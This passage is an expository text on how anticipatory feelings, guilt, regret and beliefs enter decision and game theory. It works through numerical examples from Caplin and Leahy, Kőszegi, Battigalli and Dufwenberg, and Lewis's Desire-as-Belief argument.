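Researchers can guard against inventing feelings to explain people's choices by asking people to rate their feelings, or by setting a rule, before anyone chooses, for which feelings each situation produces. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy set such a rule in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001) for the hope, dread and suspense people feel while they wait for a result.

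### From prospects to states of mind

Caplin and Leahy start with a prospect, which specifies the possible outcomes, their probabilities and when the agent will learn the result. A rule then maps the prospect to the states of mind it will produce during the wait and afterwards. Since the result is uncertain, the agent usually faces a lottery over states of mind, and Caplin and Leahy apply expected utility theory to these lotteries.

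For the tenant who may have to leave her flat, the rule is that an even chance produces dread until the news arrives, while knowing the answer keeps her calm. With the same utilities as before, that gives four possibilities:

| During the month | Afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Stays | 0 |
| Calm | Leaves | −2 |
| Dread | Stays | −2 |
| Dread | Leaves | −4 |

If the landlord tells her in a month, she has an even chance of each outcome with dread, which is worth −3. If he tells her today, she has an even chance of each outcome with calm, which is worth −1. The chance of leaving is the same in both cases, so early news is worth 2 units to her.

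Her preferences about the flat still violate independence, but her preferences over lotteries between the four rows satisfy it, since each lottery is worth the average of its rows. This is because if we mix "stays for certain" with "leaves for certain" and make her wait for the result, the rule adds dread that neither had on its own. If we mix the two calm rows, she is calm whichever she gets, so the mixture is the same as hearing the landlord's decision today.

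The rule makes it harder to adjust the theory afterwards to fit her choices. If an even chance and a month's wait produce dread in one case, they must also produce it in similar cases, whatever she chooses. However, an unrestricted rule could give every prospect its own state of mind, with whatever utility fit. The theory excludes some choices only if the rule has limits. One limit that Caplin and Leahy consider is that anxiety falls as the average result improves and rises as the possible results spread out.

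Preferences over states of mind are also hard to observe. Epstein reports in *Living with Risk* (2008) that Caplin and Leahy later acknowledged this and suggested using surveys, physiological measures and brain scans as evidence. Choices alone may not be enough because, as Pope and Selten objected, some lotteries over states of mind are impossible to offer.

### Anxiety that is over before the choice

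Suppose a saver will decide at the end of the month between a safe fund and a risky one, and will see the result the next day. The safe fund is worth 5 to her and the risky one 6. If she spends the month expecting to buy the risky fund, anxiety costs her 2. Her total utility depends on both what she expected and what she buys:

| | Buys the safe fund | Buys the risky fund |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to buy the safe fund | 5 | 6 |
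| Expected to buy the risky fund | 3 | 4 |

At the start of the month, she would like to expect to buy the safe fund and then buy it, for a total of 5, because expecting and buying the risky fund gives her only 4. By the end of the month, she can no longer change how anxious she has been. Buying the risky fund then raises her total from 5 to 6 if she has been calm and from 3 to 4 if she has been anxious, so she buys it either way. If she knows herself well enough to foresee this, she is anxious all month and ends up with 4.

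Caplin and Leahy derive this kind of time inconsistency by letting the agent's utility function change, so that anxiety counts when she makes the plan but not when she carries it out. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, shows that the inconsistency can arise even if the function stays the same. At the end, the saver may still care about last month's anxiety as much as she did at the start, but she can no longer affect it. His example is a diner who would most enjoy expecting a light meal and then surprising herself with a rich one. She can't surprise herself, so she expects the rich meal and eats it, although she would have been better off expecting and eating the light one.

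The saver should be willing to give up almost 1 unit at the start of the month to bind herself to the safe fund. Frieda paid to bind herself to a gamble in the Allais case and ended up poorer on every ticket, but the saver gets a calm month in return for her fee.

Caplin and Leahy apply the idea to asset prices. Someone who owns shares may worry about them long before she sells, while a safe bond gives her peace of mind. Investors will therefore want a higher return on shares than ordinary caution about money would require, and accept a lower return on bonds. If a year with £100 in shares causes worry that an investor would pay £3 to avoid, the shares have to return three percentage points more to compensate. This could help explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets on average, and why safe interest rates have been so low. Experiments with gambles that pay out immediately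 would miss the effect, because they leave no time for worry.

### Early news and late news

Kreps and Porteus had found a way to represent preferences about timing in 1978 without mentioning feelings. In a simple version of their theory, we first work out the agent's expected utility after each piece of news she might receive. We then average these figures, but only after transforming them with a function φ, and transform the average back:

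value now = φ⁻¹(the average of φ(expected utility after the news))

Suppose a farmer will sell her crop in two months, and it is equally likely to be poor, with a utility of 1, or good, with a utility of 7. Let φ square each utility. If she will learn next month how good the crop is, the average of the squares is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so the prospect is worth √25 = 5. If she will learn only in two months, her expected utility next month will still be 4, so the prospect is worth 4, and she prefers to learn early. If φ took square roots instead, she would prefer to learn late.

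Epstein argues that this theory doesn't describe anxiety well, and the farmer's example shows why. Suppose insurance would guarantee her 4.5. Today she would insure against a risk that stays open for two months, which is worth 4 to her, but not against one that ends next month, which is worth 5. Now suppose she waits a month to decide about the two-month risk. It will then have one month left, and if she still feels the same way about such risks, she will value it at 5 and turn the insurance down. She now prefers to be insured, so she has a reason to commit today.

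In Kreps and Porteus's theory, she has no such reason. She expects to value the risk at 4 next month and buy the insurance then, even though she would refuse insurance today against a risk with one month to run. Epstein finds this unnatural if she has these preferences because she has to live with the risk. He instead assumes that she expects to rank risks with one month left the same way whatever the date.

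His theory needs only two rankings of ordinary lotteries, one for risks that end soon and one for risks that end later. The agent wants to commit herself exactly when she prefers one lottery while the result is far off but would prefer the other when it is near. This defines anxiety in terms of choice. Someone anxious about a fire may pay to commit herself to buying insurance, but she will never pay to commit herself to going without it. Someone who enjoys hoping has the opposite pattern. She may want to commit herself to keeping a lottery ticket, because she knows she will be tempted to sell it as the draw approaches and there is less hoping left to enjoy.

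Whether people prefer early or late news is not enough to distinguish Epstein's theory from Kreps and Porteus's. The theories differ when people can choose whether to keep their options open. But a wish to commit oneself isn't enough to establish anxiety, because someone who expects to become more reckless next month may also want to restrict her later choices, even if she doesn't care when she hears the result.

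Epstein's agent plans for her future feelings very calmly, which seems odd in someone driven by dread. He compares her to a person who likes coffee only with sugar and knows the sugar will be gone tomorrow. That person sensibly drinks coffee today instead of leaving herself a choice between coffee and juice tomorrow. Epstein allows that people waiting for a serious medical diagnosis may be too anxious to think this way.

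People may also want news when they expect it to be good and avoid it when they expect it to be bad. For example, a patient might welcome a test result if she is almost sure she is well, but put off opening the letter if she is almost sure she is ill. If both of Epstein's rankings follow expected utility, his theory cannot in general account for this dependence on the odds. It can if she gives probabilities unequal weight, and weighs them differently for risks resolved soon and risks resolved later.

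### Plans that confirm themselves

The saver's anxiety lowers her total utility, but it doesn't change how much better the risky fund is than the safe one. Other feelings, such as disappointment, do change an outcome's value, since an outcome can disappoint only someone who expected better. The agent's preferences then depend on her expectations, which depend on what she thought she would do.

Kőszegi's solution is personal equilibrium, which adapts an idea that game theorists had used for several players. In a personal equilibrium, the agent follows the plan she expected to follow, and given that expectation, no available act is better than the one she carries out. She can't just pick whichever expectation feels best, and if she leaves the choice to chance, she has to expect the correct probabilities.

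Suppose someone can go to a concert, which gives her a utility of 4, or stay at home, which gives her 5. Doing the opposite of what she expected lowers her utility by 3, because she had been looking forward to the other evening. If she expected to go, going gives her 4 and staying gives her 5 − 3 = 2, so she goes, as expected. If she expected to stay, staying gives her 5 and going gives her 4 − 3 = 1, so she stays, again as expected.

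Now suppose she enjoys surprising herself, so that acting against her expectation adds 3. Then she cannot be sure of either choice and be right. If she was sure she would go, staying is worth 5 + 3 = 8 and going is worth 4, so she stays. If she was sure she would stay, going is worth 4 + 3 = 7 and staying is worth 5, so she goes.

The problem has a solution if the bonus depends on how unexpected the act is. If she expected to go with probability p, going is worth 4 + 3(1 − p) and staying is worth 5 + 3p. Both are worth 6 when p = 1/3. She could plan to roll a die and go if it lands on one or two. She would have no reason to depart from this plan, and her expectation would be correct. Kőszegi proves that a personal equilibrium always exists if the agent can randomise like this and her utility varies continuously with what she expects.

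She has no reason to obey the die either, since going and staying are equally good once she expects to go with a probability of one third. Her expectation is correct only if she goes with that probability, but she doesn't prefer it to any other.

So an agent can have well-defined preferences that don't determine what she will do. When acting against her expectation lowers her utility by 3, we know the utility of every combination of expectation and act, but we can't infer whether she goes to the concert. She might go one week and stay home the next, with the same tastes and options, and strictly prefer what she does each time. A utility function defined only over going and staying couldn't represent this.

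Kőszegi and the economist Matthew Rabin found the same pattern in people who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth £50 to someone. She also feels gains and losses relative to what she expected, so each gain adds its value a second time and each loss subtracts a further twice its value. If she expected to buy the shoes at a price of P pounds, buying them is worth 50 − P. Leaving them is worth P − 100, because she gains the money but feels the loss of the shoes, so she buys at any price up to £75. If she expected not to buy, leaving them is worth 0. Buying them is worth 50 − P + 50 − 2P = 100 − 3P, because she gains the shoes but feels the loss of the money, so she leaves them at any price above £33.33. Between those prices, she does whatever she expected to do, so at £60 she may buy shoes worth only £50 to her because she expected to buy them.

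She would do better to plan not to buy them, and Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that people choose the best plan they can believe in. That seems reasonable for shoes but less convincing for a general outlook on life. As Kőszegi notes, someone who has long expected little may be too listless to study or exercise, and so get the poor results she expected. Another outlook would also confirm itself and make her happier, but seeing this may not be enough for her to adopt it.

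Options that she never takes can also matter. Kőszegi describes an athlete recovering from a knee injury, with these utilities:

| What she expects | Trains hard with a trainer | Trains hard alone | Trains half-heartedly | Doesn't train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To train with a trainer | 12 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| To train hard alone | 14 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| To train half-heartedly | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Not to train | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

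Suppose no trainer is available. If she expects to train hard alone, she will slacken, because that gives her 17 instead of 16. If she expects to train half-heartedly, she will give up, because that gives her 9 instead of 8. The only sure expectation she would fulfil is that she won't train, which gives her 4. Now suppose she can hire a trainer but can't train half-heartedly. If she expected not to train, she would hire the trainer, and if she expected to hire the trainer, she would rather train alone. If she expects to train hard alone, she will now do so, which gives her 16. She never uses the trainer, but having the option prevents her from giving up.

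Kőszegi proves that the theory adds only three kinds of behaviour to ordinary expected utility theory. The agent may have several self-confirming plans without being indifferent between them, she may be time-inconsistent, or she may care about when she receives news that she can't act on. If she shows none of these behaviours, and there is no limit to how good later outcomes can be for her, then some utility function for physical outcomes alone accounts for all her choices. This makes the theory much more restrictive than one that lets outcomes be redescribed without limit, although Kőszegi admits that the three kinds are broad. An agent who shows none of them may still have feelings about the future that affect how well her life goes without affecting what she chooses.

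Her attitude to news can be complicated even if she doesn't mind the uncertainty itself. Suppose a job seeker is equally likely to get a great job, a mediocre one or a bad one. She minds disappointments more than she enjoys pleasant surprises. Kőszegi measures this difference separately for each pair of outcomes, and in his example it is 24 for the great and bad jobs, 2 for the great and mediocre jobs, and 1 for the mediocre and bad jobs. To find the cost of remaining uncertain, we multiply each figure by the probabilities of the two outcomes and add up the results:

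(24 + 2 + 1) × ⅓ × ⅓ = 3

Learning everything now would therefore be worth 3 to her. But suppose she can learn only whether she has the mediocre job. There is a two in three chance that she doesn't, which would leave her with an even chance of the great job or the bad one and a loss of 24 × ½ × ½ = 6. The expected loss is ⅔ × 6 = 4, which is more than 3. So she would most like to learn everything, but she would rather learn nothing than learn only whether she has the mediocre job. Kreps and Porteus's theory cannot represent these preferences.

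Kőszegi's theory leaves out regret about rejected options. If the athlete later learns that another treatment would have worked better, the news cannot affect her utility, because her expectations concern only what will happen to her.

### Evidence that people value the wait

Economists usually assume that people want good things soon and bad things late. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to get or avoid various outcomes at various delays. On average, they would pay more for a kiss from a film star in three days than for an immediate one, and substantially more to avoid an electric shock in a year than to avoid an immediate one. The value of gaining or losing money fell with delay, as economists usually assume.

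The kiss and the shock in the survey were hypothetical, but Loewenstein cites earlier experiments in which people facing real shocks also tended to want them over with. He also asked 37 people how much they would have to be paid, immediately, to clean 100 hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do it in the next week and $37 to do it in a year. If they had only discounted the future, they would have asked for less to do the job later, but just two of them did.

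Loewenstein explains these answers with a model in which looking forward to something gives utility in proportion to the utility of the thing. This pleasure increases with a number α, which is higher for things that are easier to imagine, and fades at a rate δ the further in the future the thing is. The person also discounts all future utility at a lower rate, r. His formula implies that a very brief pleasure is worth putting off if α is greater than r, but a permanent one only if α is greater than δ. If r is 0.05, α is 0.2 and δ is 0.5 per year, someone would put off a kiss but would want a better flat straight away.

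In another question, 84% of respondents preferred to have a fancy French dinner next weekend rather than this weekend, if they would otherwise eat at home. When Loewenstein added a lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, 57% wanted the French dinner this weekend. An independence axiom for points in time would require people to ignore the lobster dinner because both options include it. Loewenstein argues that they have a good reason to consider it, because people live through all three weekends but get only one of two prizes decided by a coin toss. In his view, someone who already has lobster to look forward to has less need to save the French dinner.

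People who enjoy looking forward to a pleasure may also fail to carry out their plans because they keep postponing it, the opposite of giving in to temptation. If it was worth saving a bottle of wine until June, it may be just as worthwhile in June to save it until September. Loewenstein gives the example of children who hoard their Halloween sweets until they go stale. But someone who keeps putting off the wine may stop believing that she will ever drink it, and then she can't look forward to it. Her pleasure therefore depends on a plan that she can expect herself to carry out, as in a personal equilibrium.

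Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden (2010), in *‘Let me dream on!’ Anticipatory emotions and preference for timing in lotteries*, tested whether people enjoy waiting for a real prize. They gave 65 students in Amsterdam €40 each and had them buy a ticket for the Dutch lottery, either for that night's draw or for the next night's. The students had to bring their tickets back on the second evening, so nobody could collect a prize earlier by choosing the earlier draw. They chose under three sets of prices, and the researchers then picked one set at random to count:

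| Prices | Tonight | Indifferent | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tickets €7 | 27 | 24 | 14 |
| Tomorrow's ticket 10 cents cheaper | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| Tonight's ticket 10 cents cheaper | 45 | 11 | 9 |

At equal prices, 27 of the 65 people preferred tonight's draw and 14 preferred tomorrow's. Nine chose tomorrow's draw even when it cost 10 cents more, which is hard to explain if people care only about the money and the odds. But most of the preferences were weak. When tomorrow's ticket was 10 cents cheaper, the number who chose tonight's draw fell to 13.

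The students then rated possible reasons for their choices on a seven-point scale. After allowing for price, each extra point for expected thrill raised the odds of choosing the later draw by about 30%, and each extra point for curiosity lowered them by about a third. The students gave these ratings just after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. But the results suggest why no single assumption about feelings will suit everyone. Kocher and colleagues point out that if a wide spread of possible prizes always caused anxiety, as Caplin and Leahy assume in one version of their theory, it would be hard to explain why anyone plays the lottery.

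When the students had to choose a second ticket, 46 of the 65 wanted it for a different night from the first. This fits the idea that two evenings of hope are better than one evening with twice the chance of winning. However, students without a ticket for a draw expected to do a dull task while the others checked their results, and many also gave this as a reason for their choice.

During the wait, the students reported much more hope, excitement and curiosity than anxiety or irritation. But when Kocher and colleagues compared four feelings students had expected with four they later reported, only 2 of the 16 correlations were significant even at the 10% level, about what chance would produce. Students who expected a thrill were more likely to choose the later draw, but there is little evidence that they predicted their feelings correctly.

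## Games in which payoffs depend on what the players believe

Hope and dread depend on what a person expects for herself, but people also care about what others expect of them. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, describe a traveller who tips a taxi driver exactly what she thinks he expects, because she would feel guilty if she gave less. Her utility is

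money she keeps − θ × (amount by which the tip falls short of what the driver expected)

where θ measures how much guilt matters to her. Suppose she has $20, θ is 2, and she thinks the driver expects $3. Tipping $3 is worth 17 to her, while tipping $2 is worth 18 − 2 = 16 and tipping $4 is worth 16. If she thought he expected $5, she would tip $5.

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what several people do. In the ordinary theory, a player's utility, or payoff, depends only on how the game ends. When a passenger tips a driver, for example, each tip has a fixed utility for the passenger, so the best tip cannot depend on what the driver expects. We could treat "$3 when he expected $5" and "$3 when he expected $3" as different outcomes, but the driver's expectation is a prediction about the tip, so we cannot tell which outcome a $3 tip leads to until we have worked out how the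 game will go.

Rabin showed in 1993 that the ordinary theory is too narrow. In his example, a man and a woman each choose between the opera and a boxing match. If both go to the opera, she gets 1 and he gets ½. If both go to the boxing, he gets 1 and she gets ½. If they go to different places, both get 0. In Rabin's theory, people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are unkind. In one equilibrium, both go to the boxing, and she strictly prefers the boxing. In another, hostile equilibrium, she goes to the opera and he goes to the boxing, each giving up ½ to deny the other 1. She then strictly prefers the opera. He is at the boxing in both cases, so utilities that depend only on where the two of them go cannot produce both preferences.

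The ordinary theory can handle some concerns about other people's beliefs. *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, by Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2020), gives an example in which a teacher asks a student a yes-or-no question that she cannot answer. A correct guess is worth 5 to her and passing is worth −2. A wrong guess is worth −5 if her classmate doesn't know the answer either, but −15 if he does. Guessing is worth 0 on average if he doesn't know and −5 if he does, so she guesses in the first case and passes in the second. The theory can handle this example because the classmate's beliefs concern a fact that was settled before she spoke. It cannot represent a player who wants to surprise someone, because surprise depends on beliefs about what that player will do.

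### Beliefs about beliefs

In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's utility depends on both the game's outcome and the player's beliefs before it starts. These beliefs form an infinite hierarchy. Bob has beliefs about what Ann will do, about what Ann believes he will do, about what she believes he believes, and so on. In equilibrium, all players act in the best way given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct at every level. Personal equilibrium applies the same conditions to a single agent and her expectations about herself.

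One of their examples involves bravery. Bob can act boldly or timidly, and Ann only watches. Let q be the probability that Bob thinks Ann assigns to his acting boldly. Acting boldly is worth 2 − q to him and acting timidly is worth 3(1 − q):

| q | Bold | Timid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ½ | 1½ | 1½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bob is timid if he knows Ann is sure he will be timid, and bold if he knows she is sure he will be bold. If he knows she thinks the two equally likely, he is indifferent, so that belief can be correct too. The game has three equilibria, although only Bob makes a choice. An ordinary game with one active player cannot have three separate equilibria like these, because either one act is best or several are equally good and every mixture of them is an equilibrium.

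Bob's utility is 3 when Ann expects timidity and 1 when she expects boldness, so he would be better off without his reputation for courage. But he can't get rid of it by being timid this once, because Ann already expects boldness, and timidity would then give him 0.

An extra option can also hurt a player by changing what others expect. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (Geanakoplos, 1996) analyses an executioner who wants the hanging to surprise the prisoner. Being free to change his mind leaves the executioner much worse off, even though it seems to help him, because it changes what the prisoner expects.

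### Guilt in a game of trust

In the 1989 theory, the only beliefs that can affect a player's utility are that player's own initial beliefs. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extends the theory so that utility can also depend on beliefs that players revise during the game, on other players' beliefs and on plans. Its main example is a game of trust. If Ann doesn't trust Bob, each gets $1. If she does, Bob can share, which gives each $2, or grab $4 and leave her with nothing.

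Ann cares only about money, so she trusts Bob only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that he will share. Bob feels guilty if he disappoints her. Sharing is worth 2 to him and grabbing is worth 4 − 5β, where β is the probability of sharing that he thinks Ann had in mind. He therefore shares if β is above ⅖. There are three equilibria:

- Ann is sure that Bob will share, so she trusts him. Grabbing would be worth −1 to him, so he shares.
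- Ann is sure that Bob would grab, so she doesn't trust him. Bob knows that she expects nothing from him, so he would indeed grab.
- Ann thinks the chance of sharing is ⅖, which is too low for her to trust him. Bob would be indifferent between sharing and grabbing.

There is reason to expect the first equilibrium if Bob revises his beliefs after seeing Ann's move. Suppose Ann trusts Bob. He can infer that she thought the chance of sharing was at least ½, or she would have kept her dollar. So β is now at least ½, grabbing is worth at most 1.5, and he shares. If Ann can foresee this, she trusts him. The other two equilibria survive only if Bob treats her trust as a mistake that reveals nothing about what she expected. This argument requires Bob's utility to depend on his revised belief, which the 1989 theory does not allow.

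Bob's utility can also depend directly on Ann's belief, even though he can't observe it. If grabbing is worth 4 − 5α, where α is the probability she assigned to sharing, he has to average over the values of α he considers possible, which gives 4 − 5β. He therefore makes the same choices as before, but in this version he cares about her disappointment rather than his own guilt.

Plans matter because what Ann expects to receive depends partly on what she means to do. Suppose she could destroy her $2 after Bob shared, and planned to do so. She would then expect nothing, so Bob wouldn't let her down by grabbing. Yet when he grabs, the game ends the same way whether she planned to destroy the money or keep it.

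The 2009 theory assumes that people carry out their plans. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) drops this assumption, so Bob can wonder whether Ann meant to trust him. Suppose he would give up $1.50 to spare her $1 of disappointment, and he thinks she was sure he would share. If she trusted him on purpose, she expected $2, and grabbing is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to him, so he shares. If she had planned to keep her dollar and trusted him by accident, she expected only $1, and grabbing is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so he grabs.

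A simple utility function can involve the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Suppose Bob's utility is his own guilt or regret plus half of Ann's utility, and hers is her own feeling plus half of his. To evaluate an outcome, he has to consider what she feels (with weight ½), what she thinks he feels (¼), what she thinks he thinks she feels (⅛), and so on. The later terms hardly matter, and most applications need only beliefs about behaviour and beliefs about those beliefs.

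Anger is harder to model as utility maximisation. Someone who punishes an unfair partner may not feel better afterwards, so she may not be maximising the utility she expects to experience. Battigalli and colleagues still treat her as maximising, but they add a second term to the value of each act. This term can be proportional to the money the act takes from the person she blames. One formula can then describe both feelings and impulses, provided we fix the size of the extra term in advance.

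### When an equilibrium exists

Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that a psychological game has at least one equilibrium if each player's utility varies continuously with beliefs. Their basic proof covers games with finitely many players and moves, in which everyone sees each move and chance plays no part, though the theory extends to other games. Their equilibrium requires each player's choices to be best at every point in the game, including points nobody expects to reach.

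The proof first assumes that players sometimes slip, so every act has at least a tiny probability of happening. Because beliefs must be correct, the probabilities of all the acts determine the entire hierarchy of beliefs. By continuity, there is then some set of probabilities at which players choose worse acts only by accident. As slips become rarer, these probabilities approach an equilibrium of the original game.

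If payoffs are not continuous in the players' beliefs, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose Bob can be bold or timid and wants to surprise Ann by doing whichever she thinks less likely. If she thinks them equally likely, he prefers to be bold. So if Ann gives boldness a chance of ½ or less, Bob strictly prefers to be bold, and she should have been sure he would be. If she gives it a chance above ½, he strictly prefers to be timid, and she should have given boldness no chance. Ann therefore cannot have a correct belief about what Bob will do. As with the concert-goer who enjoys surprising herself, the problem goes away if the value of each act rises continuously with how unexpected it is.

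A utility function can easily include a sharp cut-off. Bjorndahl and colleagues, for example, count someone as surprised only if he had given zero probability to the action actually taken. They note that the games they define do not always have an equilibrium.

Even with continuous utility, a game may have no equilibrium in which the players are sure what will happen. Suppose that in the trust game Bob feels no guilt but wants to repay kindness. His utility is his money plus 4/3 × his kindness × Ann's kindness. His kindness is 1 if he shares and −1 if he grabs. Ann's kindness in trusting him is 3/2 − β, because trusting him is more generous if she thinks he will probably grab the $4.

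If Bob thinks Ann was sure he would share, her trust looks mostly selfish to him. Sharing is then worth 2⅔ to him and grabbing 3⅓, so he grabs. If he thinks she was sure he would grab, sharing is worth 4 and grabbing 2, so he shares. In the only equilibrium, Ann trusts him and thinks there is a ¾ chance that he will share, which makes both acts worth 3 to him. By contrast, an ordinary game in which players take turns and see every move always has an equilibrium in which each player makes definite choices.

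Proving that players can have correct beliefs doesn't show that they will. Battigalli and colleagues call the assumption that players correctly predict one another "very questionable". They also study what players can deduce from each other's rationality, as Bob did when Ann trusted him. In addition, they study patterns of behaviour that can persist because nothing the players observe contradicts their beliefs, even if some of those beliefs are wrong.

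### Do people act on what others expect?

Most experiments on guilt use either trust games or dictator games, in which one person decides how much money to give another. In a well-known trust experiment that Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg published in 2006, a person in Bob's position could cooperate by rolling a die, which might still leave Ann with nothing, as Battigalli (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Trust and Guilt Aversion*. Ann learned only how much money she received, so she could not tell a selfish partner from bad luck. Bob also had to commit before he knew whether she would trust him. He therefore had little reason to worry about what Ann would think of him afterwards, but he could still feel guilty about letting her down. People who thought their partners expected cooperation were more likely to cooperate, as guilt aversion predicts.

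The same pattern could appear even if nobody felt guilty. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Half the people in Bob's position might always share and half might always grab, whatever Ann expected. If the sharers guessed that she put the probability of sharing at 70%, and the grabbers guessed 40%, the researchers would find a strong correlation between generosity and beliefs about her expectations, but the generosity would have caused the beliefs.

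One remedy is to ask Ann what she expects and show Bob her answer before he chooses, so that his belief about her expectation comes from her and not from his own intentions. Ann must not know in advance that he will see the answer, or she may claim to expect more than she does. Bob may also react differently to being told what she expects than he would to his own guess.

Guilt and reciprocity also have opposite effects. A guilty Bob shares more when he thinks Ann expected more, but a reciprocal Bob shares less, because her trust then looks less generous. If half the subjects give $1 more when they think their partner expects more, and half give $1 less, the average doesn't change. In *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?*, Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016) thought this cancelling might explain why earlier studies of how people in Bob's position respond to their beliefs had been inconclusive. They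 tested for it and found little evidence.

People may also care whether an expectation is reasonable. Balafoutas and Fornwagner reported in 2017 that giving in a dictator game first rises with what the giver thinks the recipient expects, and then falls. The traveller's formula cannot produce this pattern. With θ above 1, she would match any expectation she could afford. A utility function for guilt therefore seems to need a term for what the other person has a right to expect.

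Researchers can test for guilt without asking people about their beliefs. The research summary *Guilt and Fairness* describes an experiment in which guilt and a dislike of inequality should have opposite effects. As an illustration, suppose sharing gave Ann $3 instead of $2 and still gave Bob $2. If Ann is as confident as before that Bob will share, she now expects more money, so grabbing disappoints her more and Bob has a stronger reason to share if he is motivated by guilt. But sharing now leaves Bob with less than Ann, so he has less reason to share if he dislikes inequality. The researcher only needs to check whether people in Bob's position share more often after the change.

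### What players learn when the game is over

When people care about what others believe, information that arrives after the last move can affect their choices, which it cannot do in ordinary game theory. Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate this with a model by Douglas Bernheim, in which people choose how brightly to dress. Everyone has a favourite brightness between 0 and 2, but wants others to think that it is 1, the fashionable level. If others can judge only by the clothes, and would assume that anyone not dressed at 1 has a taste of 0 or 2, everyone may dress at 1. If others will learn people's true tastes anyway, conforming gains nothing, so everyone wears what they like.

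Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, apply the same idea to regret. At the end of the game, each player compares the money she received with the most she now believes she could have expected from a different choice. Her utility is

money − θ × regret

In the simplest version, regret equals the gap between the two amounts. Her belief matters because she may never find out what would have happened.

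Suppose someone can take a safe £1 or a gamble with a 60% chance of paying £2 and a 40% chance of paying nothing. The gamble pays £1.20 on average. Let θ, the weight she puts on regret, be 2. If she will learn the gamble's result whichever option she chooses, the safe option has a 60% chance of leaving her with £1 of regret, so it is worth 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2. The gamble has a 40% chance of leaving her with £1 of regret, so it is worth 1.2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4.

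Now suppose she will learn the result only if she gambles. After choosing the safe option, she believes that the gamble would have paid £1.20 on average, so her regret is only £0.20:

| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| She always learns the result | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| She learns it only if she gambles | 0.6 | 0.4 |

She gambles in the first case and plays safe in the second, although her choices lead to the same sums of money with the same probabilities.

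In the first case, regret makes her unhappy but cannot change her choice, however large θ is. Since she always learns the result, the best she could have done doesn't depend on what she chose. Her expected utility is therefore

(1 + θ) × expected money − θ × expected best result

The last term is the same for both options, so she chooses the one that pays more on average. Battigalli and colleagues prove this for any single player facing chance, if her regret is proportional to the gap, she makes one choice without knowing the chance event, and she learns everything at the end.

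Regret also depends on whether chance events would have turned out the same way if the player had acted differently. An investor who stays out of the stock market can look up what her shares would have earned. Someone who skips a casino bet and tosses a coin at home cannot tell from the coin whether the bet would have won. The investor may feel much more regret, even if the sums of money and the probabilities are the same in both situations. A description of the game therefore has to specify how chance events would have turned out after moves that nobody made.

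Another player may take advantage of this regret. In one example, Bob has a job offer from an agency and asks for more time because he may get a better offer elsewhere. The agency would most like him to accept now, would next prefer to give him more time, and least wants him to turn the job down. If Bob would later find out that a better job had been available, and he is sufficiently averse to regret, he would not accept now, so the agency gives him more time. If he would never find out, accepting is less painful, so the agency refuses the extension and he takes the job.

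## Whether desire can follow belief about what is good

In a psychological game, a player's beliefs about other people affect how much she likes an outcome. Some philosophers have proposed a closer connection between belief and desire, in which a rational agent wants things exactly as much as she believes them to be good. Her beliefs about what is good would then determine her whole utility function. David Lewis called this the Desire-as-Belief thesis and argued in 1988 that it contradicts decision theory.

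Lewis wanted to defend David Hume's view that beliefs and desires are separate, so that no belief requires a rational person to have a particular desire. In *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, Lewis (2009) points out that Hume described some "passions" as calm. When people seem to act on their judgement against their feelings, they may therefore be acting on a calm desire. For example, a teacher who gives the top mark to a student she dislikes may have a calm desire to be fair, in which case her belief did not move her on its own.

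For any proposition A, the thesis is

Des(A) = Prob(A is good)

where desirability runs from 0 to 1. If a resident is 70% sure that a new road would be good, the road has a desirability of 0.7 for her. The thesis is about rational agents, so the fact that people often want what they think is bad doesn't refute it. It is also not only for those who believe in objective values. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) note in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, "A is good" could just mean that A would satisfy the agent's own desires. If Lewis is right, a rational agent can't match her desires even to her beliefs about what would satisfy them.

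### Lewis's proof

The proof adds two assumptions to the thesis. One is the usual rule for learning, that after learning E, an agent's credence in anything equals her earlier credence in it given E. The other, called Invariance, is that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. Jeffrey's formula seems to support Invariance, because its weights are probabilities given A, and learning A doesn't change them.

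Suppose the resident doesn't know whether the council will build the road.

1. By the thesis, the road's desirability equals her credence that it would be good.
2. If she learns that the council will build it, the thesis still applies. The road's desirability now equals her earlier credence that it is good given that the council builds it.
3. By Invariance, the road is equally desirable before and after the news.
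4. So her credence that the road is good must equal her credence that it is good given that the council builds it. The two propositions must be probabilistically independent.
5. The thesis covers every rational state of mind, so this independence must survive anything she might learn.

It doesn't survive. Suppose she starts out thinking the four combinations are equally likely. Then a councillor who knows whether each proposition is true tells her only that at least one of them is.

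| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds the road, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council builds the road, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council doesn't build it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council doesn't build it, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, her credence that the road is good is 1/2, both unconditionally and given that the council builds it. The news raises her unconditional credence to 2/3 but leaves the conditional one at 1/2. Under the thesis, the road's desirability is now 2/3 but would fall to 1/2 if she learned that the council was going ahead, which would violate invariance.

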